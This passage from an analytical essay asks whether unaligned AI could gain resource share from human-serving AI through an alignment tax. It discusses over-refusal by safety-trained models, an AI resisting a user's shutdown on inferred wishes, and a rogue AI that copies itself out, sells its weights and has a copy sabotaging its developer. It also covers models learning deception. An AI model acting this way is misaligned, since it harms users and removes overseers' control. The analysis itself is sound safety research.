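|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% |
| 40 | 98.7% | 86.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 8.8% | almost 0% |

If the human side starts with 99% of resources and grows 10% slower than the unaligned side, it loses about one percentage point of its share by the time the unaligned side has doubled 10 times, and almost all of its share by 100 doublings. Its share depends on how many doublings it has fallen behind. It drops below 90% when it is about 3.5 doublings behind and loses its majority at about 6.6. To stay above 90%, it can grow about 35% slower if the unaligned side has 10 doublings left, 9% slower if it has 40, and 3.5% slower if it has 100. People who disagree about whether an alignment tax of 5% or 10% would be tolerable may therefore be disagreeing about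 how much growth remains.

If the handicap is a fixed percentage of the rival's growth rate, the speed of growth doesn't affect each side's share after a given number of doublings. At 3% a year, 40 doublings take more than 900 years, and a 10% handicap means the human side grows 0.3 percentage points slower. If resources double every year, 40 doublings take 40 years, and the same handicap is a gap of almost 7 points. The human side ends with 86% in both cases, but in the second it has much less time to notice and respond.

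Economic history covers very little of this range. Soviet and American output each doubled about twice between 1950 and 1989. Over two doublings, a side that grew 10% more slowly would miss a fifth of a doubling and end up 13% smaller than otherwise. A gap of that size would be hard to notice given the disputes about Soviet output. So a growth disadvantage too small for economists to detect reliably over forty years of ordinary growth could still greatly reduce the human side's share over forty doublings.

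### A small rogue against a large incumbent

The human side's lead may also be far more than 99 to 1. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) discusses a story in which a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet. With no alignment tax, it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. Xu and Shulman call parts of this story shaky, because Alpha would start with between 100 and a million times Alice's resources. Alice could grow faster than Alpha and still end up with only a small part of the world's resources, unless the alignment tax was very large.

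They compare Alice to a rogue hedge fund employee who has $100 million, while the fund has $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much. They write that even if unethical business practices gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", catching up with the fund would take 13 years.

This is correct if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund every year, since 13 doublings multiply it by about 8,000. But in a year when the fund grew by 5%, the employee's wealth would have to grow by 110%. A commenter called Hoagy took the phrase to mean 10% growth against the fund's 5% and got 189 years. The exact figure on that reading is about 198, because the fund keeps growing while the employee catches up.

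How large a "very large" tax has to be depends on the time available. Closing a 10,000-fold difference takes a growth gap of 92 percentage points over ten years, 9 points over a century, and less than 1 point over a thousand years. Across the range Xu and Shulman consider, Alice needs between 7 and 20 more doublings than Alpha to catch up. Needing that many extra doublings is a strong objection to the idea that a small rogue AI could quickly take over by growth alone, but a much weaker objection to share drift, which can take as long as growth lasts.

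Xu and Shulman then give a reason to doubt their starting figure of 0.01%. A hedge fund is valuable because it can beat the market, which takes trading strategies as well as money. An employee who knows the strategies might leave with closer to 10% of the fund's value. If the employee's capital then doubled each year relative to the fund's, it would catch up in a little over three years instead of 13. Alice is in a similar position, because the weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) are both what Alice is and much of what Alpha paid for. Alice could sell them to a competitor, Beta.

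To estimate the price, they assume that a monopoly on the technology is worth one to three times its trillion-dollar training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta captures 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between 50 billion and 1.5 trillion dollars to Beta. Their assumptions actually give a maximum of 750 billion, but even 50 billion is a lot of money for an AI that escaped with nothing.

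Ben Pace, another commenter, questioned the step about competition. Two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production, so profits might shrink by much more than half. Xu said he was unsure too, since an extra copy of software costs very little to produce. The 10% figure for the employee is also a guess.

Selling the weights would change the starting ratio but not the growth gap, because Alpha would still have its own copy. If the sale raised Alice's side from 0.01% of all resources to 10%, a growth gap of 1 percentage point in its favor would bring parity in 220 years instead of 920, but Alice would still need some lasting advantage to get there.

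Other commenters thought the whole comparison was misguided. Donald Hobson objected that resources are not a fixed quantity that grows only through slow reinvestment. A weaker agent can sabotage a company, or arrange for its money to benefit someone other than its nominal owner. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and cited the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires with very small forces.

Much of this concerns attacks, and a stable standoff would rule out the worst of them. But Kokotajlo also pointed out that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and that perhaps no amount of money could fix this. Alpha would then own data centres whose AI did not really work for it. Humans could own 99% of resources on paper but control much less, and the calculation should start from the share they control.

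### Whether a growth gap would last

If the fastest-growing owner always ends up with nearly everything, why hasn't this already happened among humans? In a 2026 discussion of this question with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel argued that a few people or AIs who want to accumulate wealth for its own sake could come to dominate the economy, because their part of it would grow faster than the rest. Imas replied that people don't usually want this. He said that rich people eventually have enough, and that the great industrialists of the past spent their fortunes on things like libraries. But he had no answer to the point that a few exceptions might be enough to dominate the economy.

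Trammell thought such exceptions had always existed, but that what economists call dissipation shocks had kept them from taking over. In such a shock, the founder of a fortune dies, and then the heirs squander it or a foundation gives it away. Patel added that before index funds, heirs had no easy way even to keep their wealth growing as fast as the economy.

Most of these interruptions depend on human mortality. An AI that can copy itself does not have to die or leave its property to anyone with different tastes, so it could keep up a high rate of saving for much longer than any family has. A lasting gap is therefore more plausible for AI than one would expect from the history of human fortunes. Human-serving AI could also sustain a high rate of saving, but only if the people it serves let it keep reinvesting.

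Financial markets offer a more formal comparison. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a market in which some investors have accurate beliefs about economic growth and others are persistently wrong. If the investors are otherwise alike, the mistaken ones' share of wealth eventually goes to zero, but with realistic numbers this happens extremely slowly. If they also differ even slightly in patience or attitude to risk, an investor with badly mistaken beliefs can come to dominate the market.

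Patience can outweigh accuracy in this model because an investor's survival depends on the combined effect of all these traits. The growth gap between human-serving and unaligned AI would likewise depend on everything that affects each side's growth. Alignment would slow human-serving AI, but unaligned AI might also be slowed, for example by having to hide or being unable to trade openly, which could narrow the gap or even reverse it.

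## Costs that only the human-serving side pays

Human-serving AI could grow more slowly than unaligned AI because the people it works for bear costs that an unaligned AI can avoid. They train and test the AI so that it really serves them, and they review what it does. They also spend part of its earnings on themselves and refuse some ways of earning more. Such a cost supports the argument from unequal growth only if the human side can't or won't avoid it (premise 3) and if it recurs (premise 4).

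### Aiming an AI and choosing its goal

Carlsmith divides the alignment tax into the effort of aiming an AI and the burden that comes with its goal, which helps with premise 3. Unaligned AI may have to put effort into aiming too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes, an AI called Agent-4 has to find a way to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. If Agent-4 failed, it could lose the chance to achieve its goals, just as humans could.

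If aiming an AI were equally hard for every goal, the difficulty would give neither side an advantage. Carlsmith suggests two reasons the difficulty might differ. Good outcomes may be harder to measure than something like clicks, which would make it harder to train an AI to produce them. Some agents may also care less than humans do about whether their successors share their values, which saves them the work of making sure.

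Another asymmetry follows from how this argument defines the two sides. When a human-serving AI's goals drift, its resources pass to the unaligned side, but an unaligned AI whose goals drift almost certainly stays unaligned, so the shares don't change. The human-serving side therefore has to prevent drift to keep its share, while unaligned AI as a group does not.

Premise 4 is easier to assess if we separate the ways a cost can make an AI less competitive. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. A late system causes a one-off loss, unless every later system is also late. Worse performance and higher running costs cause losses every year.

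In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI improves itself so fast that the first project to finish wins. A rival project loses if it takes 100 days longer, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, billions of AIs gradually come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and it hardly matters who started first. Share drift is much more like the gradual takeover, so in a stable standoff humans should prefer an alignment method that takes longer to develop but is cheap to run over one that is ready early but expensive to run.

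Kokotajlo's tentative example of a cheap method that takes longer to develop is value learning, which trains the best available AIs to have human values. His example of a more expensive method that would be ready sooner is iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AIs to imitate humans and then scales them up.

### What safety training costs in performance

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing an AI's general abilities before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

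$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's weights before and after the training. A positive number means that the model has lost ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this research back to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, which indicated that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones.

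In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest losses. They took a model with 32 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it separately on two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In DirectRefusal, the responses contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is much longer. They then gave the model three mathematics and science tests and 1,000 new harmful questions. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average test score. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions.

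Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But one of their results suggests that crude training caused part of the lost ability. When they trained another model on SafeChain, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 49% to 41%, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because the model didn't become safer, a gain in safety can't explain its lower science score.

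Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, designed a method to avoid the loss. Each step of training moves a model's weights in some direction. Let $g_s$ be the direction that improves safety fastest and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning fastest. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, the method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

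This method removes the part of the safety step that would worsen reasoning. For small enough steps, the rest still improves safety and does almost no harm to reasoning. The training also included reasoning problems.

Tice and colleagues intervened earlier, while their models, which had 6.9 billion weights, were still learning from general text. About 1% of that text was invented documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. All the models then went through the same later training. Each test question offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, and came with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the invented documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

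The studies used different tests, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Model and method | General score without the alignment training | With it | Safety result without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion weights, DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | 60.4% harmful answers | 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion weights, SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | 60.4% harmful answers | 30.8% |
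| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | 49 | 45 | 34% misaligned choices | 9% |
| Sun and colleagues, 1.5 billion weights | 45.9 | 47.4 | safety score of 31.0 | 82.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 65.5 | 64.8 | safety score of 44.0 | 92.8 |

Sun and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion weights, whose general score rose by half a point. That change is too small to mean much, because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, and a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by two-thirds of a point. The averages also obscure losses on single tests, such as a fall of 6 points on a coding test for the 7-billion-weight model. But other methods the researchers tried at these sizes lowered the average score by up to 9 points, so the choice of method matters.

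Safety training can also reduce a model's productivity in ways that general tests miss, because the model may keep its abilities but refuse to use them. When Sun and colleagues gave their models harmless requests that looked dangerous, the original model refused about 5% and the safety-trained one refused 48%. Extra training on harmless requests brought the 48% down to 22%. Such requests are far less common in ordinary work, but an AI that turns down legitimate jobs is less productive than its test scores suggest.

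Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like these. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall. The newer results favour the second view and fit Carlsmith's expectation that better technique could bring the cost of aiming an AI close to zero.

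But these results are weak evidence about the AI that matters for share drift. Refusing to help with a crime, or choosing the better of two options, is much easier than faithfully managing an economy for decades. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far behind the best ones, and they could not afford to repeat each training run to measure how much results vary by chance.

Nobody knows how to convert test scores into growth rates. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only at the end of the initial training, the average score fell from 49 to 47, a loss of about 4%. If that meant the human side doubled its resources 4% fewer times than its rival, a human side that started with 99% of resources would still have 97% after the rival had doubled 40 times, and 86% after 100. So even a small loss of performance could matter, but only if it persisted through a very large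 amount of growth.

### Could the alignment tax be zero or negative?

The tax would be negative if alignment made an AI more capable. The usual example is training on human ratings of an AI's answers. This made chatbots less toxic and much better at following instructions, and companies adopted it because customers preferred the result. Other techniques might also improve both safety and capability. For instance, an AI that is good at predicting how its actions affect people may be safer and easier to work with.

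An aligned AI should be compared with a rival that has had all the training that makes an AI capable and none that serves only to keep it loyal or harmless. Arguments that alignment improves performance often use a raw model that ignores instructions as the comparison, but such a model is not much of a competitor. If a safety technique improves performance, an unaligned AI can adopt the useful part. The alignment tax, meaning the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI aligned, can therefore probably get close to zero against a well-informed rival, but not far below it. Trust might be an exception, because people may prefer to do business with an AI that works for humans, and an unaligned AI could get this benefit only by deceiving them.

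Whether humans have to keep spending on alignment depends on how alignment problems change as AI improves. If humans build one trustworthy AI that is good at alignment research, it might align its successors with little further trouble. The human-serving side would then mostly lose the time it took to reach that first success. If each generation fails in new ways, humans would have to pay for research and testing every time.

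Even recurring research spending need not put human-serving AI at a large disadvantage. Developers can spread the expense over millions of copies of a model they train once, and a fixed expense becomes trivial as the economy grows. Huang and colleagues' safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Lost performance is more serious because it affects every copy for as long as it runs.

### Human review and delay

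Humans may also delay using an AI that already works while they check it. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law should slow the use of AI to improve AI. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models.

Suppose the human side goes through ten of these waits, each lasting 90 days, and unaligned AI doesn't wait at all. Suppose also that resources normally double every year, but the human side's resources stop growing during each wait. The human side then loses 900 days of growth, or almost two and a half doublings, and by the share formula its share falls from 99% to about 95%. The table gives the results for other waits and growth rates.

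| Length of each of the ten waits | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| 60 days | 99.0% | 96.9% | 49.4% |
| 90 days | 98.9% | 94.7% | 8.8% |

The same rule could therefore do almost no harm or be ruinous, depending on how fast the rival grows during the wait. At one doubling a year, the two sides would be equal after about 27 waits of 90 days. If a regulator fixed the length of the wait while growth was slow, the rule would impose a much larger handicap if growth later sped up.

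These figures probably overstate how much the human side would lose under Amodei's rule, because the rule would not stop the human economy. Companies could keep doing research with older models and use the new one for other work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait before each improved model could be used, starting in January 2027. The median delay was about two months for fully automating AI research, and three and a half to five months for automating nearly all white-collar work. If resources double every year, losing five months once would leave the human side with 98.7% of resources.

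Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. By Lifland's estimates, keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

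Anthropic also postponed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But Lifland's model suggests that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. A delay that hurts a company may therefore have little effect on how fast AI advances.

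When Anthropic waits, it loses ground mainly to other companies run by humans, and a law would make its American rivals wait too. Amodei also thinks that careful companies benefit from their caution. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice brought them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in it. This "Race to the Top", as he calls it, could reduce what human companies lose by being careful, but it would not affect an unaligned AI that did not need to recruit people.

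The necessary delay might also be much longer than Amodei suggests. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. If the human side stopped growing for five years while unaligned AI doubled its resources every year, the human share would fall to 76%. The loss would still be one-off, provided the slowdown ended with an AI people could trust.

The delay from reviewing individual decisions is more likely to recur, and it takes up a larger share of total time as AI gets faster. If an AI takes ten hours to plan a project and a person takes one hour to check the plan, the check uses 9% of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster but the person doesn't, the check takes half of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the check takes 91%. Humans could avoid most of this delay by checking a sample of decisions or by using other AIs as reviewers.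 They would then be relying on the reviewers' alignment, so faster review depends on having largely solved the aiming problem first.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Dai saw a tension between deferring to users and keeping up with an unaligned rival, because people make many mistakes in pursuing what they want. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its users' real goals and pursues them directly, and unaligned AIs may be looking for errors to exploit. Dai counted the inability to understand a subtle strategy as one of these mistakes. If people veto every plan they don't understand, their AI can't match a rival whose best plans are too subtle for people to understand.

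Christiano replied that his human-serving AI would act on what its users would want after reflection, rather than obey them so literally. It would use everything that unaligned AIs know to judge which resources are worth having. Users would not need to understand a plan themselves, as long as they, or a process they trusted, could evaluate it, possibly with help from other AIs.

Dai saw a danger in this answer. A user might try to switch the AI off when the AI believes that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. If the AI acts on that belief, the user loses an important safeguard. Giving an AI more freedom to interpret its instructions reduces the harm from users' mistakes but makes it harder for users to correct the AI's own mistakes.

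Deferring to people keeps reducing the human-serving side's growth, because people can make a new mistake with every decision. How much depends on which decisions they keep for themselves. Deciding what the resources are eventually for should reduce growth very little, since people can put it off until the resources exist. Approving each investment could reduce it a lot. If people trusted their AI with investments and kept control of what the resources are for, they would lose little growth, but they would need strong grounds for that trust. Dai's objection therefore seems strongest for the period when AI is already highly capable and people are right not to trust it fully.

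### Resources spent on human lives

Humans want to enjoy some of their resources before the far future. Christiano thought this would give only a one-time advantage to an AI that spends everything on the future. Whether he is right depends on how human spending changes as people get richer.

If growth comes entirely from reinvestment and people always spend a tenth of their income on consumption, the cost recurs every year. With a yearly return of 20%, the human side grows at 18% and an AI that reinvests everything grows at 20%. If the human side started with 99% of resources, it would lose its majority after about 230 years. A higher return would make this happen sooner, but at any return the human side completes 10% fewer doublings than its rival in the same period.

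The result is very different if people spend a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed fraction. Let $c$ be that amount. The human side's resources after $t$ years are then

$$H(t) = \left(H_0 - \frac{c}{r}\right)e^{rt} + \frac{c}{r}$$

A fund of $c/r$ would pay for the spending forever. People can in effect set this fund aside at the start, and the rest of their resources grow at the full rate. Spending a fixed amount each year equal to a tenth of their initial income therefore has the same long-run effect as losing a tenth of their resources once, and their share settles at 98.9%.

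Spending can also grow without producing a lasting gap, as long as its growth rate $q$ is below the return $r$. The fund then has to be $c/(r-q)$. With a 20% return, spending that starts at a tenth of income and rises by 10% a year has the same effect as losing a fifth of all resources at the start, and the human share settles at about 98.8%. So Christiano's claim holds if human spending eventually grows more slowly than human wealth, but not if they grow at the same rate.

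People have generally spent more as they became richer, which counts against Christiano, but it is hard to see how this could continue through dozens of doublings. Suppose people kept spending a tenth of their income, and the human side completed 36 doublings while unaligned AI completed 40, or 10% fewer. Human spending would have risen almost 70-billion-fold. A fixed number of people could hardly use that much for ordinary comforts. To spend it, they would need a vastly larger population, enormous projects, or contests for status in which people spend whatever they have. If people want none of these things, most of the cost of human consumption is one-off, though it could still be large if they spend heavily in the early years.

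An AI serving humans has to keep them safe as well as comfortable because, as Christiano points out, they may have to stay alive to work out what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no one to protect, and it could threaten to release a plague. The human side might also have to shield people from manipulation, since changing what they want would change what their AI does. Cutting people off from uncontrolled conversation would help, but many would hate to live that way.

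An extreme way to reduce these costs would be to store people somehow and revive them later. Christiano thinks this would be workable, though he expects that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. He also notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be as easy to threaten as human bodies. In a stable standoff, deterrence should reduce some of the cost of protection. This cost is mostly one-off if the number of people and the danger to each person stay about the same, but it recurs if the human side has to spend a constant fraction of its income to keep up with better ways of hurting or deceiving people.

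### Moral and legal limits on gaining resources

Human-serving AI would have some disadvantages even if people could align it perfectly and wanted to spend almost nothing on themselves. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with good values follows moral rules against lying, cheating and stealing that a paperclip maximiser may be willing to break. The most competitive methods might also involve exploitation or tyranny, which would be bad in themselves by human standards.

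The size of this disadvantage depends on how much an AI gains by behaving badly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In marketing, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive claims. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The models did this even though El and Zou had explicitly told them to stay truthful.

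Simulated audiences are good enough to show that training an AI to please an audience can make it less honest without anyone intending this. The human side might therefore get deceptive AI merely by training for commercial success. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of how profitable deception is, because some of the extra sales could have come from better writing. To measure how much honesty reduces sales, researchers would have to compare these models with ones given the same amount of training under an effective ban on lying. Real customers can also return a product, warn their friends or sue, which a simulated audience reacting to one message doesn't do.

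Suppose, however, that deception accounted for the whole 6.3% and permanently raised a seller's income by that much. If both sides reinvested everything, the honest side would double its resources about 6% fewer times than the dishonest side. If the honest side started with 99% of all resources, it would have 95% after the dishonest side had doubled 40 times. The dishonest side's advantage would be smaller if customers learned to avoid dishonest sellers. It would also be smaller in an economy where machines mostly build more machines, because persuading people would then contribute little to growth.

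Liberal societies have been very successful, which supports the common expectation that honesty and fair dealing pay in the long run, but Carlsmith warns against relying too much on this record. It covers about a century and a small part of the range of possible political arrangements, and it comes from a world in which human workers were essential. A government that mistreats its workers and scientists may lose their cooperation, but it might be able to copy AI workers that never object.

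Legal limits are easier to apply to both sides than moral ones. If a law against fraud applies to everyone, an unaligned AI that trades openly has to obey it or risk losing its property. It could break the law in secret, but then it might have trouble borrowing money, enforcing contracts or attracting customers. The law puts only the human-serving side at a disadvantage when the unaligned side can break it without consequences, for example because it controls its own territory and a stable standoff protects it there.

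Kokotajlo thinks the gains from cutting ethical corners may be small, in which case they would matter only when competition on cost and performance was extremely intense. This is reassuring if the contest ends soon, but he also observes that, given enough time, minor differences in cost and performance can overcome differences in luck. Even a small disadvantage from a moral limit would recur for as long as people kept to that limit.

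## Risks that a human-serving AI would decline

An unaligned AI might also grow faster because it takes bigger risks. If an experiment had a 1% chance of destroying everything a company owned, the company might reasonably decline it, while a less careful rival would run it and usually profit. This supports premise 3 only if bigger risks produce faster growth and humans can't or won't take the same risks.

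### Indifference to destruction

Christiano lists recklessness among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. Agents that don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents can't copy. He mostly had in mind technologies that could cause extinction, but he also mentioned commitments that help in bargaining and might sacrifice part of the universe. For example, an agent could commit to wrecking a galaxy unless its rivals backed down, and then have to do it if they refused.

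He considers recklessness a minor problem, because deliberately wiping out humanity seems much easier than doing it by accident. Few people are trying to kill everyone, but he doubts they are rare enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this view depends on current technology and could easily be wrong.

This reasoning is about extinction and has little bearing on growth. It also seems weaker in a stable standoff, where the threat of retaliation discourages deliberate destruction but doesn't prevent accidents.

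Dai pointed out that some people want to end all life, for instance to eliminate suffering, and might build AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage. But the argument from unequal growth doesn't apply to an AI of this kind, or to one that is completely indifferent to destruction, because Premise 1 requires an unaligned AI with something to lose and retaliation couldn't deter either of these.

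Such an AI could still be much bolder than people. If it valued a second factory as much as its first, it would accept a 60% chance of doubling its resources and a 40% chance of losing them all, because it would come out 20% ahead on average. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on that bet, because a second fortune is worth much less to them than the first. The AI would still not attack a rival if it expected to lose more from retaliation than it gained from the attack.

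Carlsmith suggests that agents that are merely less reflective or cautious might also win, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. He imagines an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would object to this if it thought about it, but it never does. An AI might overlook a danger in the same way and do well as long as nothing went wrong.

### When more risk means faster growth

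Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips on baseball games over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even odds. Each tip is right with probability $q$, and the gambler bets a fraction $\ell$ of his money every time. His long-run growth rate per bet is

$$G = q\ln(1+\ell) + (1-q)\ln(1-\ell)$$

At even odds, a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he bets a fraction $\ell = 2q-1$ of it each time, where $q$ is the probability that his tip is right. If his tips are right 60% of the time, that means betting 20% of his money, which then grows by about 2% per bet. Betting 10% gives him 1.5%, and betting 40% makes him slowly poorer. Betting everything maximises his expected wealth, but he is certain to go broke if he keeps doing it.

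Kelly showed that a gambler who always bets the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) adds that if any available bet has a positive expected return, the growth-maximising stake is above zero. So a side that refuses every risk usually gives up some growth.

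Investors use a similar formula. Suppose a risky asset returns $\mu$ a year more than a safe one on average, and its yearly return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An investor who keeps a fraction $f$ of their wealth in the risky asset will, in the long run, outgrow the safe asset by

$$\mu f - \frac{\sigma^2 f^2}{2}$$

The first term is the reward for taking risk, and the second is the growth lost to fluctuations. For example, someone who gains 50% and then loses 50% has only 75% of what they started with. Doubling $f$ doubles the reward but quadruples the loss, so growth peaks at $f = \mu/\sigma^2$ and then falls. Values of $f$ above 1 mean borrowing to invest.

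The table uses $\mu = 10\%$ and $\sigma = 20\%$, which put the peak at $f = 2.5$. The last column gives the typical time before a human side that starts with 99% of resources loses its majority to a rival that invests at the peak.

| Fraction at risk, $f$ | Long-run growth above the safe return | Growth of expected wealth above the safe return | Time until the human side loses its majority |
|---|---|---|---|
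| 0.5 | 4.5% | 5% | 57 years |
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 102 years |
| 1.25 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 147 years |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 25% | never |
| 4 | 8% | 40% | 102 years |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 37 years |

Growth peaks at a certain level of risk, and taking either more or less than that reduces an actor's share. An AI at $f = 4$ grows no faster than a human side at $f = 1$, although its expected wealth grows much faster. At $f = 5$ it would steadily lose share to the humans. Carlsmith's incautious agents therefore have an advantage only if their rivals are further from the peak than they are.

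Nobody would know $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for a new technology. If the true value of $\mu$ was 5%, an investor who chose $f = 2.5$ would gain nothing over the safe return, while one who chose $f = 1.25$ would gain 3.1%. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) finds that when $\mu$ is uncertain, the best amount of risk falls the longer the investor needs to survive. It notes that practitioners commonly take half the risk that Kelly's rule recommends. In the table, halving the risk gives up only a quarter of the growth, but over a century or two that is enough for the human side to lose its majority.

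Kelly's result also requires the gambler to reinvest his winnings and choose the size of his bets. If he could bet only one dollar a week and couldn't reinvest, Kelly says, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A company can't always choose the size of its bet either, because some dangerous technologies can't be tried on a small scale. It can't release a tenth of a self-replicating machine, so a cautious company might have to forgo the machine entirely.

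Rare disasters make it hard to tell whether a rival is taking too much risk. Suppose unaligned AI normally grows one percentage point a year faster than the human side but sometimes has an accident that destroys 90% of its resources. One accident every 230 years on average would cancel its advantage. People might watch their share fall for two centuries and wrongly conclude that taking the risk produces faster long-run growth, only because the accident hadn't happened yet.

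### Which investors survive in markets

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but investors change prices by trading with one another. As Sandroni explains in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that in such a market, if everyone saves in the same way, the investors who follow Kelly's rule and maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows the rule, the investors with the most accurate predictions don't necessarily end up with the wealth.

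Later work seemed to make attitudes to risk irrelevant. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied markets in which investors can bet on every possible outcome. When total resources also stay within fixed limits, each investor's fate depends on a survival index:

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_s p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{p_{i,s}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures patience, $p_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $p_{i,s}$ is the probability that investor $i$ gives it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Investors whose index is below the highest one eventually lose everything. For example, an investor who gives a 70% chance to an outcome with a true chance of 60% falls behind an equally patient investor with correct beliefs by about 2.3% per round. But if the mistaken investor has a $\beta$ of 0.98 and the other has 0.95,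 the mistaken one grows richer faster.

These results don't settle whether a reckless AI would win. The model assumes that investors become desperate for more as their consumption approaches zero, so it excludes anyone willing to stake everything on one outcome. It also excludes rapid, unlimited growth, where share drift matters most.

In a growing economy, a less risk-averse investor can take over the market despite having worse beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, warn against attributing this to risk-taking, because it would also happen in an economy with no risk. Their model uses one number for both a person's dislike of risk and their reluctance to postpone consumption when they expect to be richer later, so the less risk-averse investor takes over by saving more.

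In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) separated these two traits. He found that investors with less accurate beliefs can then dominate or survive alongside better-informed ones in a broad range of plausible cases. In his model, an optimist earns more by holding more of the risky asset, loses some growth to larger fluctuations, and may also save more or less, according to QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*.

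The numbers in the table show how overoptimism can make an investor's wealth grow faster. Suppose almost all investors have correct beliefs and hold $f = 1$. A small optimist thinks the risky asset returns 25% more than the safe one, when the true figure is 10%, so it holds $f = 2.5$. Its investments grow 4.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. By QuantEcon's formulas, if the optimist's dislike of risk and its reluctance to postpone consumption are equally strong, it spends so much because it expects to be rich that its wealth grows about 11 points a year slower than theirs. If its optimism doesn't affect its spending, its wealth grows 4.5 points a year faster.

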